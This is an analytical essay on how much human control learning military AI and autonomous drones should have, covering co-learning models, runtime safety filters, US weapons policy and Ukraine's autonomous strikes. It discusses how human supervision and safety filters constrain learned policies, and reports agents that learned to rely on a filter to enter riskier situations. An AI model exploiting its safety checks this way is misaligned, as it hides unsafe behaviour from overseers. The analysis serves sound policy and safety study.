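*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* goes further than the Cycle-of-Learning because the person learns too. Its model has four parts. Adjustable autonomy raises or lowers the agent's authority as the mission, the agent's confidence and the surrounding uncertainty change. Multi-layered control keeps people monitoring the agent and accountable for it. In bidirectional feedback, the agent explains its reasoning and doubts, while the person corrects it and labels what it should consider. In collaborative decision-making, the person and the agent weigh options together, with reasons and confidence levels for each.

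The researchers turned this into equations that track six quantities over time, including the human's expertise, the agent's competence and the human's workload. The agent's authority, for example, changes at the rate

k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is the human's trust, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The k's set how much each one counts.

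The model's one test case was a hypothetical cyberattack that would shut down an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour. A human and an agent had to judge whether the expected harm to civilians, such as broken data links to hospitals, was proportionate to the military advantage. At first both learned and their trust improved. Then trust collapsed, the agent lost its authority, and the planned attack lost much of its military advantage. The operation counted as proportionate for only 44% of the time, so under the model's rules the planners would have to delay it, change it or call it off.

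No soldiers took part, and the researchers chose the numbers. With their values (0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 for the k's, and 0.35 for σ), the formula alone lets authority keep rising when trust is zero, as long as S stays above 0.25. Other safeguards in the model may prevent this, but it is an odd property for a rule meant to tie authority to trust.

A deeper problem is that the agent's competence rises with human feedback because the researchers wrote the equations that way. The simulation can show what would follow if operators' feedback worked, but not whether it does work. The researchers call the model effective because it reproduces behaviour one would expect from military doctrine, such as withdrawing authority under uncertainty. That makes the model a reasonable way to state the idea precisely, but it doesn't test the idea.

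### Does the conclusion follow?

If all the premises are true, someone should keep changing the agent after delivery and will need operators' knowledge to do it. But it doesn't follow that a single operator should make those changes in the field.

An army can use what its soldiers know without having each agent learn from its own operator. If rewards are hard to write, engineers can collect demonstrations and preferences from a hundred soldiers at a training ground and test the resulting policy before anyone relies on it. If conditions change, they can gather corrections from every unit each week and send out one tested update. If only the aim has changed, the operator just needs to give the agent a new order. *Reinforcement learning framework for collaborative agents interacting with soldiers* (Barton and Asher, 2018) calls for agents to be "teammates rather than tools", but one of its proposals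 is to tailor an agent's behaviour with surveys about particular military jobs. That would fit the agent to scouts or mechanics in general, without it learning from any individual soldier.

The Mars planner also complicates the argument. It is one of the best examples of software that fits its users, but they didn't train it. Designers watched them and changed the algorithm. The users suggested pinning things, and an agent that took their feedback at face value might have learned to do that instead.

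Learning from one person can also make the agent harder to work with. Klein and colleagues point out that more adaptable agents may be less predictable, and that operators may be reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) recommends repeated experiments in realistic conditions so that soldiers discover where their machines fail. Those findings are less useful if the machine soon starts behaving differently. Klein and colleagues also note that organisations with high turnover use set procedures to replace the shared experience their members lack. Such procedures work poorly with a drone whose behaviour depends on its last operator.

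Supporters of field teaching can reply that the alternatives are too slow. A weekly update doesn't help a crew that discovers at noon that the enemy's decoys have square roofs, especially if jamming has cut the link to headquarters. Some knowledge is also too local for a central team to collect, such as which tracks flood, or that this platoon wants its drone kept behind the ridge. As for predictability, a soldier who taught the agent to do something has some reason to expect it. Klein and colleagues themselves say that members of skilled human teams become predictable to one another through long experience together, partly because they develop habits peculiar to their team.

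This is a good reply, but it only supports letting the operator change a limited set of things, such as preferred routes or how long to hover, rather than retrain the agent at will. The agent could keep a list of what it had learned, which her replacement could read, keep or erase, and engineers could collect the useful lessons and test them for everyone. The robots whose trainers could alter only the settings of an existing navigation program were close to this. The square-roofed decoys fall outside these limits because teaching the agent about them means changing what counts as a target. The crew needs to teach that lesson most urgently, but it is also the one that most needs checking first. The reply also assumes that a soldier can teach a useful lesson in the time she has.

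The premises give even less support to a seamless join between person and machine, if "seamless" means that the operator doesn't notice it. Klein and colleagues reject the advice to build systems that are "barely noticed". In their example, ice builds up on an aircraft's wings while the automation quietly compensates. The crew learn of the trouble only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and they then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft with no time to prepare.

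Hagos and colleagues use "seamless" to describe coordination between people and machines towards shared goals. They have a fair point, since coordination takes time and attention, which soldiers are short of, and Klein and colleagues list limiting these demands as one of their ten challenges. But reducing the effort of coordination is different from hiding it from the operator. Fixed alarms don't solve the problem, because in practice they tend to go off too early or too late. If a drone reports every gust of wind, its operator will soon ignore the reports, but if it reports nothing until it can no longer hold its position, it will already be falling when she takes control.

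## The case for a supervised tool with fixed behaviour

The crew of the iced-up aircraft got into trouble because they couldn't see what the automation was doing. People who want a supervised tool take this as a general warning. They want to see clearly where the person's role ends and the machine's begins, and they want the machine to behave in the field as it did in its tests.

### Someone has to have decided

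Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a person should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He draws on his experience in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers up a mountainside in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and the mistake left two Rangers wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

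This story is an odd choice because it shows a well-informed person making the wrong decision. Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome, and that weapons that pick their own targets may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. But his commander knew at once who had made the decision and could ask him why.

Suppose a drone had chosen the location instead, using a policy that one sergeant had taught it in May and two others had corrected in June. An investigator would find that several people had contributed to the shot but none had chosen it. The officer who launched the drone would be formally responsible, though he might have been unable to know what the sergeants had taught it. With a fixed tool, the engineers are responsible for how it behaves, the testers for how it was tested, and the operator for the decision to use it in that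 situation.

A visible decision point is a safeguard, however, only if the operator has the time, information and authority to refuse. If she has two seconds and one blurry picture, approving mostly makes her someone to blame, and people tend to accept machines' suggestions too readily anyway.

### Tool or teammate

Calling the machine a teammate blurs this division of responsibility. Soldiers trust a human teammate partly because he shares their danger, has to live with the consequences of his actions, and will probably notice if an order makes no sense. Even a drone that lands perfectly has none of these qualities. If the word "teammate" leads soldiers to expect them, they will check the drone less often than they should.

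The National Academies committee considered Ben Shneiderman's objection to the word. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a device can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control, and that designers are wrong to treat the two as a trade-off. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to shoot. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Groom and Nass doubted that robots could earn the kind of trust people give human teammates, and preferred robots that complement people to robots that imitate them.

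Soldiers have a fairly good idea of what a dog can't understand but a much poorer idea of what a machine can't, so the committee's comparison with military dogs doesn't settle the question of trust.

### A test result belongs to one version

Suppose a test team lands a drone 3,000 times without a crash. If the landings are independent and resemble real ones, the team can be 95% confident that the drone crashes less than once in 1,000 landings. With a crash rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a clean run that long would be only

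(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

This result applies only to the policy that was tested. If a soldier's corrections change that policy overnight, the new one has made no test landings. It probably flies much as the old one did, but the 3,000 landings were meant to replace that kind of assumption with evidence. An engineer changing a handwritten rule can often see which situations the change will affect. But a neural network stores its behaviour in a large set of shared numbers, so correcting one kind of approach can unintentionally alter others.

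Testers can't foresee every lesson that tired soldiers and cunning enemies will teach a drone that learns. This limits what they could find out by giving thousands of copies different lessons and checking each one afterwards, as a supporter of learning agents could propose. Testing gets easier if the lessons can change only a few settings.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. The argument is partly legal. A commander has to judge beforehand whether an attack will distinguish fighters from civilians and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and she can't do that without knowing roughly what the weapon will do.

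A weapon that keeps learning isn't necessarily unpredictable in this sense, because it might only be adjusting how high it hovers. But on this argument, whoever fields it has to show that its effects are still predictable after each change.

### What the rules require

US policy is more permissive. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase, and Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive also doesn't require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that those words appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. A commander can therefore exercise judgement by deciding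 where and when to launch a weapon, without anyone approving each shot. If the weapon can't finish within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

The Department of Defense requires testing of changes made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. They must do this twice, before formal development and before fielding.

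If each correction from a soldier counts as a change, a drone that learns in flight would need new tests while still in the air. But the directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the weapon's makers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. So the directive allows frequent updates, as long as each one is tested before the weapon is used again.

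Operator-supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they target equipment to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA.

All of this describes the 2023 text, which may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of about 3 September for an update, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 points towards less human control. It describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied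 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present, so both statements can be true.

Congress may write some of these requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of how the weapon selected its targets, and central collection of reports on failures and near misses. In November negotiators were still working on the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

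In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over issues including Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier can insist on human involvement. The June memorandum then ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. An appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). For now, a supplier that wants stricter human control than the Pentagon does has little power to require it.

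### Limits around a learned policy

A tool with fixed behaviour can still contain a learned policy. Engineers can train the policy, freeze it, test it, and then add runtime assurance, a separate component that overrides the policy near a safety limit. This component can be simple enough to analyse thoroughly, which is seldom possible for the policy itself.

Take a robot vehicle that must stay at least 10 m from an obstacle. If its distance from the obstacle is d metres, it has d − 10 metres to spare. The filter limits its closing speed v, in metres per second, to

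v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 10)

At 14 m the vehicle has 4 m to spare, so the speed limit is 2 m/s. The filter cuts a 5 m/s command from the learned policy to 2 m/s and leaves a 1 m/s command unchanged. At 10 m the limit is zero.

Even if the policy always commands full speed, the vehicle never gets closer than 10 m, because it has to slow down as the spare distance shrinks. If it starts 14 m away and drives as fast as the filter allows, the spare distance after t seconds is

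4 × e^(−0.5t)

which is about 1.5 m after two seconds and 0.5 m after four.

This guarantee holds only if the vehicle can brake hard enough. A vehicle driving at the limit must decelerate at a rate, in m/s², equal to half its speed in m/s. At 2 m/s that is a gentle 1 m/s², but at 10 m/s it is 5 m/s², which may be impossible in mud. If engineers can count on only 3 m/s² of braking, they also need to cap the speed at 6 m/s.

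The filter must also run often enough and receive accurate measurements. If it checks only every three seconds, a vehicle 14 m from the obstacle and approaching at 2 m/s will be 8 m away by the next check. A sensor that overstates the distance by 2 m can cause the same violation, however often the filter runs.

A filter like this can enforce only limits that engineers can express as measurable quantities, such as distance, speed, battery charge or the edge of an approved area. It can't enforce a rule like "Don't shoot civilians", because it would have to recognise a civilian, and that usually requires the learned software that the engineers couldn't fully check. The supervised tool depends on its supervisor for such decisions.

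The filter also does not require the policy inside it to stay fixed. An engineer could let the policy keep learning while the filter kept the vehicle 10 m from obstacles. Supporters of fixed behaviour can answer that the vehicle might still drive to the wrong village while keeping that distance.

### The Air Force's satellites

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has built a prototype that combines learned control, a filter and a human supervisor. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission in which one or more spacecraft fly around a satellite to inspect it. A neural network, trained on the ground by reinforcement learning, decides when a craft should thrust or turn, and a filter checks its commands before they reach the craft.

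The filter enforces 14 safety limits. One, much like the vehicle's, slows the craft as it nears the satellite. Others keep delicate sensors away from the Sun, keep the battery charged, and keep the craft on a path that won't cause a collision if its thrusters fail.

The programme uses two kinds of filter. A switching filter hands control to a simpler, verified controller if the learned commands would break a limit. An optimising filter looks for the smallest change that makes a command safe, by choosing the action u that minimises

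‖u_desired − u‖²

among the actions that respect the limits. In the vehicle example, 2 m/s is the closest safe speed to 5. The optimising filter disrupts the mission less, but some limits, such as total fuel use, don't fit the mathematics, so the programme enforces those by switching.

The operator is on the loop. Before the mission, engineers train several agents with different priorities, such as saving fuel or working fast. The operator sees the path each agent would take and picks one. She can also set the safety limits, rank them by importance, and override the agent with scripted commands. A timeline is meant to show her when and why the filter intervened. Hobbs and colleagues chose to have the operator state her goals through controls instead of having the agent infer them. They call this human-AI teaming, but Shneiderman could reasonably call it a tool, since the agent learns nothing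 from her.

The researchers had hoped to let the operator change the agent's priorities during the mission, but the method wasn't mature enough to put in the interface. They found many more opportunities for an operator to direct the filter, which engineers had designed by hand, than to direct the learned agent. This gives some support to the fixed-tool view, because the hand-designed part was the easier one for people to steer.

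The programme also found that agents trained with the filter on could become dependent on it, entering riskier situations and relying on it to correct their actions. The remedy was to make safe behaviour part of the reward, for example by deducting points whenever the filter intervened. A soldier who taught an agent with a filter on might create the same dependence without noticing, because the filter would hide the agent's unsafe behaviour.

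The evidence is still thin. The mission exists only in simulation and in a laboratory where small drones stand in for satellites, and Hobbs and colleagues left studies of operators for later. The freedom the interface gives the operator also makes the system hard to test. If she could switch each of the 14 limits on or off, there would be 16,384 combinations, before counting the values she can set. Engineers would have to restrict her choices to combinations they had tested, or show mathematically that the rest were safe.

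Fixed behaviour is no guarantee of safety either. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft, which followed a pre-programmed plan without human help, accidentally hit the satellite it was supposed to approach. (This was not the later DART, which hit an asteroid on purpose.)

### What soldiers asked for

Some soldiers who would use these weapons have told the Army what they want. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of conference slides from the Army's Armaments Center, reports on four questionnaires that soldiers answered at demonstrations, exercises and live-fire events between December 2023 and September 2024. In the most relevant one, 88 soldiers were asked for written advice to engineers who develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Another surveyed 140 soldiers about battlefield robots in general. Two smaller ones, with 22 and 10 respondents,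 covered how confident an AI would have to be before the soldier acted on its report.

Soldiers preferred manual control and visual displays to full automation or voice commands, which they thought would work badly in the chaos of battle. They wanted kill switches, a display of the system's status and, if it wasn't burdensome, control over the system's lethality. One piece of advice was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me." They most often asked for a weapon that was reliable, simple to use and didn't slow the unit down.

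These answers support visible controls more than fixed behaviour. The slides summarise the written advice without percentages and describe no comparison between a fixed weapon and one that soldiers could teach. Soldiers may also favour joysticks because they are used to them. Their wish for control that isn't a burden could even support learning, since an agent that has already learned how its operator likes to work needs fewer instructions. Soldiers' stated preferences are also weak evidence of what would work best in combat.

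### When the tested behaviour goes out of date

Supporters of teaming reply that engineers test a fixed policy against the enemy they know about, so the square-roofed decoys would keep fooling every drone that uses it. The directive partly accepts this, because it calls for monitoring to identify when changes in the environment require more testing, even if the software has not changed. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents that recognised shifts in their human partner's role did better than agents that kept to one role.

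Defenders of the supervised tool can accept retraining between missions, provided that each new version passes the old tests plus new ones based on the day's failures. Engineers can number the versions and keep the old one in case something goes wrong. The policy doesn't change during a mission, so the operator always has a tested version.

How much retesting is needed can depend on the change. If testers have already covered every safety distance from 10 to 20 m, a crew can switch from 10 to 15 m without waiting for more tests. A retrained driving policy behind an unchanged filter needs a full set of simulated runs and probably some real ones. Changing what counts as a target may require a new senior review.

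In the meantime, soldiers can adapt how they use the machine. When the decoys appear at noon, the crew could set the drone to ask for approval before attacking anything with a square roof, if its designers had provided such a setting. This would take up some of the crew's attention, but the drone wouldn't have to learn anything. An army could let crews tighten limits immediately and loosen them only after testing. Even tightening isn't always safe, because an interceptor that holds its fire more often lets more drones through, and a vehicle that must keep farther from obstacles may get stuck.

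The retesting also has to be fast. A memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule makes sense for equipment that hasn't changed, but somebody would have to decide after each nightly retraining whether a system had changed materially.

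The Pentagon may have fewer people to make such judgements. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command running by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If retesting takes weeks, crews will have to use either an outdated policy or an untested one while they wait.

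## The case for acting without the operator

The main argument for letting machines act without an operator is necessity. In Ukraine, an operator often can't reach the machine she supervises, because Russian jamming has cut her radio link or Russian drones are hunting her. Proponents don't usually claim that software has better judgement.

CSIS's March 2025 paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The interviewees broadly agreed that autonomous machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, though nobody had put this into a written strategy. But they wanted people to keep deciding when to attack. An operator can stop steering a machine and still choose its target, and the case for giving up steering is much stronger than the case for giving up that choice.

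### Why the operator can't always take part

The radio link is a piloted drone's weak point. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment, so the pilot loses control of the drone just before it hits. Larger jammers cover wide areas, and Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones. Even when the link works, the pilot may see the video two or three seconds late. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place it has already left.

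Operators are also targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, amid attacks by Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit. The figure warrants caution because it comes from an opinion article that doesn't name the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 17, 2025* (2025) describes Rubikon striking Ukrainian supply routes, which is evidence of the danger but doesn't confirm the 70% figure.

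Replacements are scarce. The Cipher Brief puts frontline units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. It also cites Mykhailo Fedorov's admission, on becoming defence minister, that 200,000 troops had gone absent without leave. Fedorov has since left the ministry and started an "Army of Robots", according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

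Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for drones, argues forcefully that speed justifies autonomy. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he contrasts machines that decide in microseconds with human control that takes minutes, hours or days. He says that if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, "we've lost". Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in this argument, and few attacks depend on decisions made in microseconds. But Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, long-range drones that it launches at Ukrainian cities, reach 500 to 600 km/h, so one can travel up to 10 km if it takes a minute to find the right officer.

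Finally, one person can't steer many machines. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, gives one operator five bombers to save manpower, as Mukhina reports in *One pilot, five bombers* (2026). On a supply run in October 2026, a ground robot drove 93% of a 20 km route by itself and a person took over for the other 1.4 km, according to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*. The unit's commander wants one dispatcher to oversee several such robots.

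Suppose each robot needs help 7% of the time, at random. A dispatcher with five robots would face two or more requests at once about 4% of the time, and a dispatcher with 14 robots about a quarter of the time. Real requests wouldn't be random, because a jammer or an ambush tends to stop several robots together.

### What software did by late 2026

Software had most clearly taken over the last few hundred metres of an attack. At a test that NPR watched outside Kyiv, a pilot flew a drone by hand, selected a moving car and let go of the stick once the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that this kind of guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026.

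Software also handles navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare roads, rivers and contours with stored satellite images to locate themselves when jamming makes GPS useless. The ground robot's route was also known in advance, because a laser scanner had mapped it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that the run took place in the Kharkiv sector, where the robot was working for the Lava regiment.

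Fedorov announced an air-defence interceptor that automated 95% of the work of destroying Shahed drones. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), he explains that the operator selects the target with one click, and the interceptor flies to it and guides itself in. The remaining 5% therefore includes the most important decision, the choice of target.

Ukraine's official position is that a person makes that decision. Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Two weapons are hard to reconcile with these rules. One is the Octopus interceptor, which The Cipher Brief describes as designed to work without approval of each intercept. The other is the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets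 in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), the weapons expert Nick Brown says Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and have AI direct them onto targets "as they find them". Perhaps someone confirms each target over a radio link, but if not, the only human decision is whether to launch.

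Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that Ukraine tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. According to a drone engineer quoted by UNITED24 Media, ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions with no link to an operator. Operators then sent other drones to look and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

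Not every Ukrainian developer wants to go this far. Irina Terekh, who runs the missile and drone maker Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that she still believes a human should make the final decision.

### How much automatic guidance helps

Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small piloted drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. With automatic guidance at the end, CSIS puts the rate at about 70 to 80%. If each drone has a chance p of hitting, an army needs on average

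1 / p

drones per hit. That is about eight at 12%, and 1.3 at 75%, which fits the finding that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. For a pilot who already hits half the time, the saving is only from two drones to 1.3. So the software helps most where skill is short, and soldiers can learn to use it in anything from half an hour to a day.

These numbers come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the software, not from a controlled comparison. A "hit" means hitting the tank or trench anywhere, not necessarily where it would do the most damage. The hit rate of manually flown drones is also uncertain. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official put it at 30 to 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If that is right, the average gain would be much smaller.

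Pilots also disagree about AI targeting. One told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit had tried were "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly against vehicles on rough ground. Another hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and said he could not have done it without the software, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

The government ran a more systematic test in September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Companies passed with two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. A drone with hit rate p passes such a test with probability

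3p² − 2p³

At a hit rate of p = 0.5, the chance of passing is one half, so a company could pass with a fairly mediocre drone. A hit rate of about 76% would make six passes out of seven the expected result, close to the figure from the interviews. But seven companies are a small sample, and the published scenario includes no jamming or decoys.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, adds that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September. That shows rapid adoption, but it doesn't mean that accuracy also rose tenfold. All these figures measure how often drones hit their targets, not how often software would choose the right target if no person chose it.

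### What the recordings teach

The software can fly without its operator partly because footage from operators' earlier flights helped to train it. CSIS describes how the defence ministry's Avengers team turned drone footage into training data. People labelled the equipment in the video, following common rules that covered factors such as image resolution and season. A recognition model was then trained to reproduce their labels. The team tested models on separate footage, including tanks in bushes or under anti-drone nets, so that a model couldn't pass by memorising its training data.

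A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Small models also suit the cheap computers on drones.

Here, the model mostly learns to recognise what was in front of the pilot's camera, whereas the agent in the landing experiment learned from demonstrations to copy how people moved the joystick. In The Fourth Law's module, a separate algorithm handles the flying. SkyFall may be an exception. Particle News' *Ukraine demonstrates AI-assisted interceptor drones* reports that the company used more than 10,000 videos of interceptions to teach guidance as well as recognition, but Particle News is a news aggregator and therefore a weak source.

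People also have to keep teaching these systems. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that drones with machine learning still needed a person to modify and train their models for new or complex surroundings. CSIS reports that Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises incoming drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Its engineers then update every station remotely. Critics of field teaching prefer this kind of central update, and it works in a real war. But if an attack drone's update took as long, the drone could keep attacking decoys for a week.

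### Giving an aircraft a task

The US armed forces have tested a middle course, in which a person gives an uncrewed aircraft a task and software does the flying. In September 2025 the Navy worked with the company Shield AI, whose Hivemind software piloted a BQM-177A target drone. Ceder (2026) describes a further step a year later at the Gray Flag exercise in California, where Navy planners wrote a mission plan specifying what to do and when, sent it to an MQ-20 Avenger and watched the aircraft carry it out. The Navy presented this as a way to connect existing planning tools to autonomous aircraft. A plan that sets both the actions and their timing leaves the software fairly few decisions.

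In another test in 2026, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send tactical commands to an MQ-20 in the air. The flight lasted three and a half hours, according to Airforce Technology, and showed that the tablet, the data links and the aircraft's software worked together. Because the pilot wasn't also flying the F-35, the test showed little about whether a pilot could do both at once.

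An October 2026 test came closer to that. An F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, one of two uncrewed jets the Air Force has ordered into production, and the jet's software carried them out in real time. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* attributes this account to the Air Force. The same type of aircraft had earlier switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight.

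These tests are good evidence that people can stop steering. They don't support removing people from the mission, because a person set the task each time. The tests in which pilots gave commands also depended on a working data link, which Ukrainian crews can't count on. A plan sent before take-off avoids that problem, as long as the situation doesn't change on the way.

### What necessity doesn't prove

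The argument shows that a person can't take part in every action, but it doesn't rule out people teaching the software before a mission, limiting what it may do, or correcting it afterwards.

The parts of this argument also support different conclusions. If the enemy hunts operators, an army can move them somewhere safer and still keep them in control. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe places, according to The Cipher Brief, and Fedorov's near-term goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. Moving operators farther away makes them safer but more dependent on their link, so jamming considerably strengthens this part of the case for acting without them.

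Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, but a cable is no use to a drone travelling 100 miles. A flight that long gives an operator time to choose a target, but the drone's pictures have to reach her first, and that is the obstacle. Speed alone rules out human approval mainly in interception and in the last seconds of an attack.

A person can limit what a drone does even without a link to it, by restricting it before launch to an area, a period of time and a few kinds of target. A simple check on board can enforce the area and the time. The area matters even when recognition is good. Suppose a drone watches a road used by 100 trucks, ten of them military. Its software detects 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On average, it will flag nine military trucks and 4.5 civilian ones, so a third of its targets will be civilian. On a road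 closed to civilian traffic, the same software would make none of those mistakes. A commander who restricts the drone to such a road can therefore prevent more deaths than a slight improvement to the software would.

Correction afterwards is difficult because a one-way attack drone destroys its own camera, and if it has no transmitter, the footage is lost. That is why the operators in the reported 2024 test had to send other drones to find out what had happened. An army could have a second drone film some of the attacks and use the footage for retraining. Without some such record, operators can learn less from the most independent drones than from any others.

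### When waiting costs lives

The humanitarian objection is that when software picks the target, no person has decided to kill those particular people. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that the user of such a weapon doesn't choose or even know its specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike.

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to the operators who had launched them towards a petrol station. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. This account comes from a Hindustan Times report on a New York Times investigation. In the investigation, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with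 fully autonomous targeting.

The software may have picked roughly what its operators wanted and then missed, which can also happen with a piloted drone. But a pilot watching the video could have turned the drone away on seeing people nearby, though someone who had chosen a petrol station in a city might not have done so. Nobody could have stopped this drone after launch, but one strike isn't enough to tell whether these drones kill civilians more often than piloted ones.

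The Cipher Brief argues that more civilians and soldiers may die in a mass drone attack if people must approve every intercept than if a supervised system fires under rules set beforehand. Suppose 30 Shaheds arrive together and one operator needs ten seconds to approve each intercept. Approving all 30 takes five minutes, during which a drone flying at 600 km/h travels 50 km. More operators would shorten the delay, but Ukraine is short of them.

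This reply is strong for interceptors, whose targets are drones with nobody on board. A mistake usually wastes an interceptor, although it could also bring down a friendly aircraft or drop debris on a street. The reply is weaker for attacks on trucks and soldiers, where a wrong choice kills someone directly and waiting usually means missing a target. Azhnyuk could fairly answer that a supply truck that gets through carries shells that kill Ukrainians the next day, but a commander often has other chances to hit the supplies.

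Some critics doubt that an operator's approval protects anyone. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, that is a reason not to rely on last-second approval, but it is not a reason to take people out of decisions they have time to make, such as where to send the drones.

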